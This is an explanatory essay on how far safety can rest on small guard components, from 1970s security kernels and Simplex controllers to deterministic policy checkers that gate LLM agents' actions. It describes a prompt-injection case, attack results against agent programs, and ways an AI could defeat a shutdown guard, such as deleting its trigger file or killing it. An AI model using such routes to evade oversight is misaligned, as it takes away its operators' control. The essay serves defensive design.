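# How much safety can rest on a component because it is simple

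## The claim that small components can be trusted

Some computer systems are too large or too opaque for anyone to understand in full. An operating system can run to millions of lines of code. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind current chatbots, consists of billions of numbers set by training, and no engineer can tell from them everything the model will do. People who want to run such a system safely often add a much smaller component, called a guard, whose only job is to stop, block, detect or confine dangerous behaviour by the large system, called the guarded system. They then argue that the combination is safe because the guard is simple.

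A guard's safety weight is the share of the claimed risk reduction that would be lost if the guard failed. The greater that weight, the stronger the argument for trusting the guard has to be. The weight is low for a guard that backs up three other protections, and close to total for one that is the only justification anyone can give for running a dangerous system.

Guards come in four common forms. A shutdown handler does nothing until it receives an order to stop, then brings the guarded system into a safe state, one in which it can do no harm, such as being powered off. An output filter reads the guarded system's answers and commands and withholds any that break its rules. It may be a list of forbidden words or a second AI model. A tripwire watches for a sign of trouble, such as an attempt to open a file that no legitimate process needs, and raises an alarm that someone or something else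 must act on. A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses the guarded system can reach, without evaluating its behaviour.

### The argument step by step

Written out, the case for resting safety on such a component has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The guarded system is too complex for anyone to verify.
2. The guard is small.
3. People can check a small thing completely.
4. Therefore safety can rest on the guard.

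The conclusion does not follow without a further premise. A complete check could establish that the guard does what its designers specified, but the argument must also assume that such a guard will prevent the harm, whatever the guarded system does. People who use the argument tend to leave this assumption unstated, though the engineers who first worked out the idea for computers stated it.

### The reference monitor

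In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was that a user with a legitimate account might write a program to take over the operating system. Hired teams had broken into every system they were known to have tried. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's answer to the problem. According to the report, even if a team failed to break in, that would show only that nobody knew how secure the system was.

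The panel proposed building security around a reference monitor, a check on every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program, against a list of what that user may do. The hardware and software that implement the monitor inside an operating system later became known as a security kernel, a name the panel already used. Anderson set three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
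- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

A monitor provides no protection if a user can alter it. Any program allowed to skip the monitor's check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements on tampering and size. Because the system's security depends on the monitor, the system can be certified only if someone can verify that the monitor works in all cases.

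Anderson applied the requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call GCOS III to read or write a file, and most of GCOS III ran with the register's check suspended, so the check did not cover every access. GCOS III itself did not meet the requirements for a monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and intruders had already got through it.

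The first of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, is "economy of mechanism", which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. They reason that most bugs show up in ordinary use because something people want stops working, but a bug that opens a forbidden path does not, because ordinary users never try that path. Finding such a bug requires reading the software line by line and examining the hardware, which is feasible only if the design is small. The principle therefore gives no reason to trust a small protection mechanism that nobody has inspected.

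The next principle on their list was "fail-safe defaults". A mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing access, which people notice quickly, while one that picks out what to forbid tends to fail by allowing access, which can go unnoticed for a long time. More than forty years later, *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security (Levchenko, 2017), still showed students the page with both principles.

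Rushby (1984) made the limits of the size requirement clearer in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*. He accepted that small, simple and localized mechanisms are easier to get right and easier to show to be right. But he observed that, of Anderson's three requirements, only the one about size describes the monitor itself. Freedom from tampering and complete coverage are properties of the environment the monitor works in.

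He explained this with an office. Clerks with different clearances sit in separate rooms, the classified folders lie in vaults, and a guard in the central hallway escorts each clerk to the vaults that the clerk may enter. Now add a door between the room for Secret clerks and the room for Unclassified ones. The Unclassified clerks can walk through, look around and copy what they find, and the guard in the hallway has made no mistake. The walls matter to security as much as he does. Engineers call the whole of it the trusted computing base: everything that must work correctly for a security or safety claim to hold. A guard can be tiny while its trusted computing base is enormous. (Rushby was writing partly because the security kernels of the day had themselves grown large.)

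### Four meanings of "simple"

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the word "simple", which can mean that a guard has little code, a simple task, or a narrow interface, or that it relies on few assumptions about its surroundings. A guard can have any of these properties without the others.

Take a program that cuts a server's power when a file appears. An operator who wants to stop the AI system on the server creates a file called STOP in a shared folder. The program looks for the file once a second and, when it finds it, tells a remotely controlled power strip to switch off an outlet. In the programming language Python, with an invented command for the power strip, it takes ten lines, two of them blank:

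```python
import os
import subprocess
import time

STOP_FILE = "/shared/STOP"
CUT_POWER = ["power-strip", "off", "outlet-7"]

while not os.path.exists(STOP_FILE):
    time.sleep(1)
subprocess.run(CUT_POWER)
```

The program is short, and its task is simple enough to state in one sentence. A tester could check that it works by plugging a lamp into outlet 7. An output filter for dangerous chemistry advice might be just as short, but nobody can state in one sentence which answers it should block. The program also has a narrow interface, since it never opens the file and receives only a yes or no. A filter that must interpret any text or image an AI system can produce gives that system far more ways to influence it.

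The program does badly on assumptions, some of which are hard to see in its ten lines. Python's `exists` function returns `False` when the file is absent, but also when an error prevents it from looking, such as the loss of the shared drive. If the drive is lost, the program therefore lets the server keep running. The design violates the principle of fail-safe defaults because the server runs unless something intervenes. The last line also ignores any error from the power-strip command, so the program can finish as if it had succeeded while the server is still on. A careful reader who knows the library would catch both faults, and a few more lines would fix them.

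Reading the program's ten lines cannot confirm the other conditions it depends on, because those are facts about the machine room and the network. The program works only if the AI system cannot delete the file in the second between two checks and cannot kill the program. The network must carry the command, and the power strip must execute it. The server must draw power only from outlet 7, though many servers have two power supplies, and the AI system must not also be running on a second machine.

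### The argument applied to AI agents

The "Orange Book", the US Department of Defense's evaluation criteria for computer security, held that in the best systems the guard, or reference monitor, is strong enough for most components to be "completely untrusted" (its introduction appears in UC Davis' *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*). Designers of AI agents would like to treat the LLM as one of these untrusted components. An agent is an LLM with tools that let it run commands, send email or change files. It also reads web pages and documents, where an attacker can plant instructions, and nobody can verify that the LLM will ignore them. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 therefore let the LLM propose actions and have a small deterministic component decide whether to allow them. This component contains no learned model and always gives the same verdict on the same input.

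*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) is a nearly pure example of the claim that small components can be trusted. In its design, the LLM can only fill in a request from a fixed list of action types. A policy checker allows or denies the request, and a trusted adapter turns allowed requests into real commands. Suppose a PDF contains hidden text telling the agent to email a secret key to a stranger. The LLM may follow the instruction and request the email, but the checker denies the request because the key is labeled confidential. The trusted computing base has five parts: a parser for the requests, the policy engine, a component that labels data and checks where it flows, the tool adapters, and a log.

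Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem that if the checker is correct and every action passes through it, no output of the LLM can cause a denied action. The theorem is true, but it nearly restates its own conditions, which are the same as Anderson's requirements, so it still has to be shown that a real system meets them. Bhattarai and Vu also say explicitly that the guarantee covers only authorization, so an agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful email.

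The boundary of trust can be less clear than a diagram suggests. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) places policy enforcement, sandbox controls and the audit system inside the trusted computing base, and LLMs and other probabilistic classifiers outside it. It also notes that some policy decisions, such as whether a document is sensitive, may depend on those classifiers. If a classifier's wrong answer can let a secret out, the classifier is part of the trusted computing base, even if the design places it outside.

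In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious guard, meant to hold against an AI system with infinite intelligence and the worst intentions. Their "rule enforcement module" sits between the AI and the machinery it controls. In a car, for example, if the AI orders a sharper turn than the rules permit at that speed, the module sends the maximum permitted angle to the steering instead. They consider it feasible to verify the module as "bug-free" because its logic is concise and its range of inputs is limited. They assume that the AI runs on a separate device from the machinery, that it attacks only through software and networks, and that people can write an adequate set of rules.

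Even if all three premises are true, the defence still depends on the operating system, which keeps the AI from going round the module by letting only the module reach the steering and brakes. A trusted computing platform, anchored in a security chip, keeps the AI from corrupting the operating system by verifying the software before it runs. But this verification shows only that the operating system is the version its makers approved, not that it has no flaw an attacker could exploit once it is running. According to premise 1, nobody can verify that a program as large as an operating system is free of such flaws.

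Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, are more exact about what their guard depends on. Tether runs each of an agent's commands in a disposable layer over the file system and records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. It translates the record into a vocabulary of eleven abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload". A monitor applies a policy to those actions, and Tether keeps or discards the command's effects accordingly. If an agent uploads a harmless report, the monitor allows it. If the agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report and repeats the same upload command, the monitor refuses, because the inventory's "sensitive" label now also applies to the report.

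The monitor is written in Lean 4, a language in which a small core program checks proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved, among other things, that adding a permissive rule can never override a denial. They also list many other components that must work, including the host operating system's kernel, the tracing layer, the file-system driver, the network proxy, the translation into abstract actions, and Lean's compiler and runtime. The translation is the most delicate of these because, if it misses an action, the monitor can correctly apply a correct policy to an inaccurate record of what happened. The team sensibly tests for such misses with randomly generated workflows, but these tests are weaker evidence than the proofs.

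A designer can also make a core small by moving its functions elsewhere. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, warn that this helps only if the moved functions lose privilege and something mediates their interactions with the core. Otherwise the move "relocates complexity without reducing authority". They attacked four popular agent programs. One of these, Nanobot, has a core loop of under 6,000 lines and leaves most functions to separate tools. Seven of the fifteen attacks that applied to Nanobot succeeded, including one in which a tool wrote directly into the agent's memory.

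Nanobot did much better than OpenClaw, a feature-rich agent that fell to all sixteen attacks in the study. Nanobot's small size may be part of the reason. But its clearest success was resisting all five attacks on sandboxing, and the researchers had turned on its sandbox, which is off by default. Its short core also didn't stop one user from extracting another user's data. That attack worked on all four agents because none of them properly separated users' sessions.

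### Three routes of failure

A guard can fail through its interface, through an assumption or through its environment.

In an interface failure, the guarded system, or someone acting through it, gives the guard an input that the guard handles wrongly. The ten-line program fails this way if the AI system can write to the shared folder and deletes the STOP file between two checks. Tether would fail this way if a command moved data by a mechanism that the translation did not recognise.

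In an assumption failure, the guard meets its specification, but the specification rests on a false belief about what the danger looks like or what would stop it. For example, outlet 7 switches off on command, but the server keeps running on its second power supply. The rule module in Wang and colleagues' car would fail this way if it enforced a speed limit that was too high for ice.

An environment failure happens beneath the guard or around it. For example, someone reboots the machine that runs the ten-line program and forgets to restart the program, or an attacker exploits a flaw in the operating system under the rule module. Rushby's extra door is also an environment failure, because it provides a way past a guard that is still intact.

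An accident can involve more than one of these kinds of failure, and the kinds sometimes overlap, but their remedies differ. To prevent interface failures, a designer can restrict what the guard accepts and study how it handles every remaining input, which is easier when the program is short. Assumption failures require someone to question the specification, and environment failures require someone to inspect the machines, networks and permissions around the guard. A shorter program makes neither of those tasks easier unless it also depends less on its surroundings.

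## How simplicity is meant to produce trust

A small program has fewer places for faults, which makes them less likely but doesn't rule them out. People can also read all of it, testers can sometimes try every possible input, and specialists can prove things about it mathematically without decades of work. A complete reading, test or proof can show that certain faults are absent.

### Code size and faults

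Larger programs tend to contain more faults, but it is much less clear that shorter pieces of code have fewer faults per line. Basili and Perricone (1984), in *Software Errors and Complexity*, counted errors in about 90,000 lines of Fortran for planning satellite missions and found more errors per thousand lines in the smaller modules. One likely reason is that many errors arise where modules exchange data, and a short module can have as many such connections as a long one. Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative Analysis of Faults and Failures in a Complex Software System*, found no clear relation between a module's size and its faults per line in a telephone-switching system at Ericsson. Both studies looked at modules inside large programs, so they are only indirect evidence about guards.

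If short code has at least as many faults per line as long code, a guard's advantage comes from having fewer lines. Suppose a team leaves one fault in every thousand lines. An operating system of 200,000 lines would then contain about 200 faults, and a guard of 300 lines would contain 0.3 on average. If faults occur independently, the chance that the guard has at least one is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26%. The guard is far less likely to be faulty than the operating system, but a 26% chance is still too high to justify relying on it alone to keep a dangerous system safe. A program can also have many more faults than the average suggests, as did the ten-line program for cutting a server's power, which had two.

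A short guard may also address a hard problem. Wassyng and Maibaum (2012) distinguish the complexity of a problem from that of the program written to solve it. They say there is enormous evidence that complex programs are hard to maintain, but call the evidence that complex problems prevent systems from being dependable "anecdotal".

### Reading, testing and proof

At 150 lines an hour, a typical pace for careful inspection, someone could read a 300-line guard in two hours and a 300,000-line operating system in 2,000 hours, about one working year. Many companies could afford that, but the greater difficulty is that faults often lie in how two parts interact. Ten parts form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, which is too many possible interactions for any reader to keep in mind.

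Exhaustive testing avoids relying on a reader's attention. The tester feeds the program every possible input and compares each output with the right answer, which requires some independent way of knowing the right answer. Each additional bit of input doubles the number of cases. At a million tests a second, the times are:

| Input to be covered | Bits | Time needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| One 32-bit number | 32 | 72 minutes |
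| Three sensors with 12-bit readings | 36 | 19 hours |
| Four sensors with 12-bit readings | 48 | 9 years |
| Two 32-bit numbers, or eight characters of text | 64 | 585,000 years |

Faster machines help less than one might hope. A thousandfold increase in speed would still leave the 64-bit case taking 585 years.

Memory inside a program adds to the number of cases to test, just as extra input does. An alarm that goes off when a 32-bit temperature reading exceeds 90 degrees has 2^32 cases, which a tester can run in a few hours. If the alarm should instead go off when the temperature has risen five degrees since the last reading, the program has to store that reading. Those four bytes of memory raise the number of cases to 2^64, which is too many to test. Some states also take a long time to reach. If a program goes wrong when a 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second overflows, a tester who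 cannot set the counter directly has to wait 497 days to see the fault.

A mathematical proof can cover all the cases without running any of them, much as algebra shows that x + y equals y + x without trying every pair of numbers. But it proves only the properties that someone has stated, and the effort required grows quickly with the size of the program.

### What regulators count as simple

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power define simplicity by whether a component can be checked completely, not by how many lines of code it has. The argument for small guards assumes that a complete check is possible, but these regulators require the designer to show it.

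DO-254 is an industry standard for electronic hardware in aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to apply it to custom chips in *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022). A chip counts as simple only if a comprehensive combination of tests and analyses can ensure that it works correctly "under all foreseeable operating conditions with no anomalous behavior". The assessment covers the number of functions and interfaces, the number of internal states and how independent the chip's parts are. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the same criterion in *AMC 20-152A*.

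A designer whose chip qualifies as simple can submit much less documentation, but must still define all its functions, verify them completely and control changes to the design. The FAA also warns that an item built entirely from simple items may itself be complex. The same may be true of a large trusted system built from many small guards.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants, divides hardware elements into two types. An element is Type A if engineers know how every component in it can fail, can fully determine how the element behaves when a component fails, and have enough dependable data to support the failure rates they claim. All other elements are Type B, which in practice includes almost anything with a microprocessor.

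An element's type affects the safety integrity level (SIL) that a designer may claim for it. SILs run from 1 to 4, and each step up means roughly a tenfold lower chance of failure. On the standard's usual route, if an element has no backup and 70% of its failures are either harmless or caught by its own diagnostics, the designer may claim up to SIL 2 for Type A but only SIL 1 for Type B. At 99%, both types can reach SIL 3, so good diagnostics can make up for complexity. Any software in the element must meet separate requirements.

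The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the strictest test of the three. Reactors use several copies of their protection equipment, but a design mistake in the software is present in every copy and can disable them all at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or mistake defeats several protections. Under *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), an applicant can remove such failures from further consideration by testing every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every transition between operating states. The applicant then does not need to add a second, differently designed system to guard against a mistake in the software.

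Thomas and Scarola (2018), in *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, examined an earlier version of the rule, which described a passing system as "100% tested", and judged that only devices with very few inputs and very few internal states were likely to qualify. At least one nuclear project had considered the method and found it impractical because there were too many combinations to test, as we would expect from the arithmetic above.

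### Sha's model of complexity and effort

A flight controller or a fast industrial process needs software that nobody can check completely. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed keeping such software and placing something simpler beside it. He supported the idea with a mathematical model in a 2001 article. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the article, lists the model's three postulates:

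- Complexity breeds bugs.
- Bugs are not equal: a team fixes the obvious ones quickly, and the last few take far more effort.
- Budgets are finite, so a team that writes three versions has a third of the effort for each.

Sha chose a simple function that fits them:

R(t) = exp(−kCt/E)

Here R(t) is the probability that a program runs for time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent developing it, and k is a scaling constant. Doubling the complexity doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it.

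The numbers here come from an exercise in *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, University of Illinois course slides that draw on Sha's. A program with complexity 1 that receives the whole budget fails once in ten years on average, so k is 0.1 per year. A simple backup has complexity 0.1. These figures allow us to compare the chance of failure within a year for several ways of spending the same budget. A "perfect switch" always detects a wrong result and changes to the other program.

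| How the budget is spent | Chance of failure in one year |
|---|---:|
| One complex program | 9.5% |
| Three complex programs, a third each, with a majority vote | 16.7% |
| Two complex programs, half each, with a perfect switch | 3.3% |
| One complex and one simple program, half each, with a perfect switch | 0.36% |

The second row uses E = 1/3, so each program survives the year with probability r = exp(−0.3) = 0.741. At least two of three survive with probability 3r² − 2r³ = 0.833, so voting does worse than a single well-funded program. For the last row, the complex program fails with probability 1 − exp(−0.2) = 0.181 and the simple one with probability 1 − exp(−0.02) = 0.0198. Multiplying them gives 0.0036.

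Replacing one of two complex programs with the simple one cuts the chance of failure about ninefold. But much of the benefit also comes from the perfect switch, which makes two half-funded complex programs more reliable than a single fully funded one. The model treats the switch as free. According to Foo, Sha acknowledged that a perfect test of results and independence between the faults of different versions are both hard to achieve in practice. If a mistaken requirement made both programs fail in one year out of a hundred, that alone would cause nearly three times as many failures as the 0.36% in the table.

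The postulates also don't require this particular formula. They would equally allow the failure rate to fall with the square root of effort. In that case, three programs with a vote would fail in 6.8% of years and the single program in 9.5%, so the model's case against voting depends on a curve that Sha assumed without measuring. The case for a simple fallback holds on this curve too, since the pair with a perfect switch would fail in only 0.19% of years.

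### The Simplex architecture

Sha's design for combining the two programs is the Simplex architecture. A complex controller does the work while a safety check watches its results. If a result fails the check, a switch hands control to a simple fallback. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that BubbleSort is correct. It sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order, which is slow. They also have ComplexFastSort, which is fast but too complicated for them to verify. They can use it safely as follows:

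1. They run the two programs in separate virtual machines, so that a fault in ComplexFastSort cannot damage BubbleSort.
2. They let ComplexFastSort reach the list only through a small verified component called "permute", which allows it to reorder the items but never to change, add or delete one.
3. They start a timer, set according to the speed that ComplexFastSort is supposed to achieve.
4. If ComplexFastSort finishes in time, a checker goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order, and the system outputs the list.
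5. If time runs out or the check fails, BubbleSort sorts the list.

Without "permute", a faulty program could turn the list 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1 and pass the check, because that list is in order. "Permute" also ensures that BubbleSort still has all the original items if it has to take over. An error in ComplexFastSort can therefore slow the system down but can't make its answer wrong. For a million items, BubbleSort may need 500 billion comparisons, while a good fast method needs about 20 million. At a billion comparisons a second, the worst case is about eight minutes instead of a fiftieth of a second.

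Sorting suits this treatment unusually well because checking an answer is much easier than finding one, the check captures everything correctness requires, and the fallback can do the whole job. A controller for an aircraft or a chemical plant seldom has the first two advantages, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha therefore uses a weaker check for controllers, which rejects any command that might make the machine unstable and accepts all others. Engineers must also verify that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have assumed possible.

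Sha's main example from industry is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it. Sha calls the 747's control laws simple partly because engineers had used them for more than 25 years. He measures "residual complexity", the number of states that people still need to check, so a complicated program can count as having none if it has already been verified. This is a reasonable way to plan the remaining work, but it makes "simple" mean something close to "already trusted". Years of good service in the 747 are also weaker evidence about how the control laws will perform in the 777.

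### The switching rule

The switch in the table was perfect, but a real one has to act early enough for the fallback to succeed. A car approaching a wall at speed v, with braking deceleration a, has to start braking at least v²/2a from the wall. At 20 metres a second on a dry road, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that distance is 25 metres. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, it is 50 metres. The rule takes one line of code, but it is safe only if someone gives it the right value for a.

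Simplex uses a more general version of the same idea, which Foo describes geometrically. Each measured quantity, such as position or speed, is one coordinate, so the machine's whole state is a point x. The machine's physical and safety limits enclose a region with flat sides. Engineers look inside this region for the largest ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, from which the simple controller can always recover. They can write the ellipsoid as xᵀPx ≤ 1, where P is a table of numbers chosen so that xᵀPx keeps falling while the simple controller is running the machine. A point inside the ellipsoid then stays inside and moves towards the desired state. If the complex controller is about to take the machine out of the ellipsoid, Simplex switches to the simple controller.

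With four measured quantities, this check needs about twenty multiplications and one comparison, so the code is simple and people can verify it. Finding P takes more advanced mathematics, but engineers do that beforehand and can check the result. The rule's assumptions are its least simple part, because P is correct only if the engineers' model of the machine is accurate enough. Chemical processes often have no precise model, and Foo notes that engineers may have to map the recovery region by experiment.

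The rule also depends on knowing where the machine is. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, Crenshaw (2008) worked with model cars that were tracked by a camera system and sometimes collided with each other. Her Simplex prototype raised the share of correct location reports to at least 99%. It also made the camera system report a confidence level, so that the cars could stop when their positions were uncertain. Stopping works well as a fallback for a model car, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop and needs a second controller that can fly it.

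Engineers now use the term "runtime assurance" for designs in which a trusted component checks an untrusted one during operation. In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) cite one version, Black-Box Simplex, which works even when nobody can see inside the complex controller and is therefore attractive for AI systems. They use the same separation to test LLMs that give advice in industrial plants. The LLM proposes an action, and an independent evaluator decides whether it is admissible. They note that their benchmark does not inherit the formal guarantees of a verified Simplex system.

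### The F-16's ground collision system

The best operating record for a guard of this kind comes from the F-16 fighter jet, where the component that nobody can verify is the human pilot. Hard turns can make the pilot faint or lose all sense of direction, and a working aircraft may then fly into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It waits until the last moment before a crash, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

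The US Air Force began using the system in 2014. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, including an unconscious student who was heading for the ground. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, and states that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division announced that Israel would install it on its F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The US Navy will fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

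This is strong evidence that a separate guard with one narrow job can save lives while a much less predictable controller flies the aircraft, but weaker evidence for the value of small code. The recovery manoeuvre is simple, but Lockheed Martin describes the algorithms that decide when to perform it as "complex". These algorithms also depend on GPS and the terrain database, as AFRL points out, so the trusted computing base extends well beyond the manoeuvre.

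The count of saves also leaves out the number of demands, or times the system needed to act, so nobody can calculate from it how often the system fails. The demands also arise by accident, since no opponent is choosing flight paths to exploit errors in the terrain map. A guard over an AI system, however, may face inputs that an attacker, or the AI system itself, has chosen to defeat it.

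## Security kernels from 1972 to the 1990s

Anderson's reference monitor existed only on paper. Over the next two decades, the US military paid several teams to build one, and their results are a good test of the claim that a small component can make a large, untrusted system safe. The teams were expert and assumed that an attacker might write any program, and most hoped to verify their work with mathematical proofs.

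### Why the military wanted a small core

The idea is slightly older than Anderson's panel. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a computer conference that an operating system for classified work must treat its users' programs as hostile. As MacKenzie and Pottinger recount in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), Peters wanted only "a few well-tested units" of code to have unrestricted access to memory. He guessed that a properly designed system would cost at most about 10% more than a minimally acceptable one.

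The Air Force took up the idea because patching had failed. Its attack teams, known as tiger teams, would break into a system, the owners would repair the holes, and the next team would get in through different ones. Roger Schell, the Air Force major who commissioned Anderson's study, had seen people spend millions of dollars securing systems "to no real avail". Anderson's panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost the Air Force $100 million a year, and it proposed an $8 million research programme.

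In *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, a 1980 Department of Defense paper, Walker explains why software security must meet a higher standard than physical security. A fence only has to delay an intruder until a watchman comes past, but someone who knows of a software flaw can exploit it quickly and repeatedly, with little risk of detection.

Schell wanted to replace the cycle of attack and repair with a task that could be finished. Mathematicians would define security, and evaluators would verify that a small kernel met the definition, so nobody would have to imagine every possible attack. A small kernel also needs few programmers, which makes it harder for a spy among them to plant a backdoor. The first demonstration kernel, which the research organisation MITRE wrote for a PDP-11 minicomputer, had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, compared with at least 200,000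 instructions in GCOS III, the operating system that Anderson's panel had examined.

### How a kernel handles a request

Most of the projects used a definition of security by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE. It gives every program and file a level: Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Writing L for the level, its two main rules are:

- **No reading up.** A program may read a file only if L(program) ≥ L(file).
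- **No writing down.** A program may have file A open for reading and file B open for writing only if L(B) ≥ L(A).

The second rule is a defence against Trojan horses, programs that do something harmful in secret while doing their normal job. Suppose an officer with Secret clearance uses a text editor in which an enemy has hidden some code. The editor opens a Secret report, as the officer intended, and then tries to copy it into an Unclassified file that a spy can read. The kernel handles the attempt as follows:

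1. The editor cannot reach the disk directly, because the hardware reserves that power for the kernel. It has to make a kernel call, which passes control to a fixed entry point in the kernel's code.
2. The kernel looks up the levels of the editor and the file in its own records, where the editor cannot alter them.
3. It tests the request against both rules, taking account of the files that the editor already has open.
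4. If the request passes, the kernel gives the editor access of the permitted kind. Here the editor has a Secret file open for reading and wants to write to an Unclassified one, so the kernel returns an error.

The kernel enforces its rules whatever the editor's code contains, and never examines that code. The rest of the operating system runs above the kernel and has to make the same calls, so a bug there may lose the officer's work but cannot leak the report to the spy.

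The hardware partly determines how small such a kernel can be. On the PDP-11, as Walker notes, disks and other devices could write directly to any part of memory, so the software controlling them had to go inside the kernel. Honeywell added a hardware module to one of its minicomputers to check the devices' memory accesses too, so the device software could stay outside the kernel.

Bell and LaPadula also proved a theorem that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every change follows the rules. Schell told an Air Force audience in 1979 that a kernel design that followed such a model was "penetration-proof", even against attacks that its designers had never considered. But McLean showed in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* that the same theorem holds for obviously insecure models. His best-known example, System Z, responds to any request by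 lowering every program and file to the lowest level. Only one level is then left, so nobody can read up or write down, but everyone can read everything. Specialists disagreed about whether System Z refuted the model, but it shows that the two rules protect nothing unless something else controls changes of level.

### Four projects and what they proved

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) spent the late 1970s trying to verify a kernel that would let people run Unix securely on a PDP-11. They concentrated on the low-level code and had verified 35 to 40% of the kernel when the work stopped. They said they could have verified the rest with enough resources. The kernel also did less than the military wanted. It checked each access against stored permissions, but a separate "policy manager" outside the kernel set those permissions.

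SRI International, a research institute in California, began its Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1973. PSOS was a whole operating system, designed in 17 layers, each relying only on the layers beneath it. The formal specification, a precise statement of what each part must do, filled 400 pages. Neumann and Feiertag, who helped design PSOS, say in *PSOS Revisited* that the team carried out only some simple illustrative proofs. The project's 1980 report suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system". The designers expected PSOS to be fast because many operations would run as single hardware instructions, but it remained a design, so nobody could measure its speed.

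The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS), which Ford Aerospace began building in 1978, was meant for daily use. Unix then had about 10,000 lines of code and 48 system calls, which the designers thought far too much to verify. *The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS)* (Perrine, 2002) reports that their kernel had only 32 calls, but they still had to split its specification into five parts to verify it. With extensive human help, a theorem prover eventually proved enough to give considerable confidence that the specification followed Bell and LaPadula's rules. The proofs did not cover the code. The Navy and Air Force used KSOS to pass messages between networks with different classifications, but a version for newer VAX computers ended in a wave of cancellations in September 1988, shortly after the first user had logged in.

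The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) developed its own kernel for the VAX as a commercial product. It was a virtual machine monitor, which makes one computer behave like several, each with its own operating system. DEC began planning it in 1981 and tested it with outside users from late 1989. The kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements, and its developers never finished the formal specification, which would have exceeded 12,000 lines. They were still confident that the kernel could earn the Defense Department's highest rating. The field test went very well, but DEC cancelled the product in 1990.

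That highest rating was class A1 of the Orange Book. It required a proof, made with an approved tool, that a system's specification followed the security model, but no proof that the code followed the specification. Officials had expected to add a class A2 for proved code, but never did. Robert Boyer and J Moore, whose theorem prover had examined the KSOS specification, called such proofs a "travesty of mathematical proof", because the program might not follow its specification. Peter Neumann of SRI replied that proving the code is irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that the quickest gains come from finding flaws in the design.

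Neumann had a good argument about where to start, but an A1 rating did not guarantee that anyone had checked the kernel completely. The specification and the code could diverge. At the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, separate teams wrote them, the programmers finished first, and the specification writers then derived the specification from the code.

Officials settled for proofs of the design because proving code was so slow. One of the few successes was the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of more than 4,000 lines. Highly trained specialists verified perhaps two to six lines of it per working day, according to an estimate that MacKenzie and Pottinger quote. At that rate, with 250 working days a year and each instruction or statement counted as a line, the kernels would have required:

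| Software | Approximate size | Specialist-years to prove the code |
|---|---:|---:|
| MITRE's demonstration kernel | 1,000 | 0.7 to 2 |
| Honeywell's SCOMP, including trusted programs outside the kernel | 20,000 | 13 to 40 |
| DEC's VAX kernel | 50,000 | 33 to 100 |

These figures are rough, and probably too low for the larger systems, whose parts interact in more ways. Fewer than 200 people had the necessary skills, so the VAX kernel alone could have occupied all of them for two to six months. MITRE's kernel would have needed one specialist for two years at most. Size therefore mattered as much as Anderson's panel had supposed, but people wanted to use larger kernels.

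### Programs that had to break the rules

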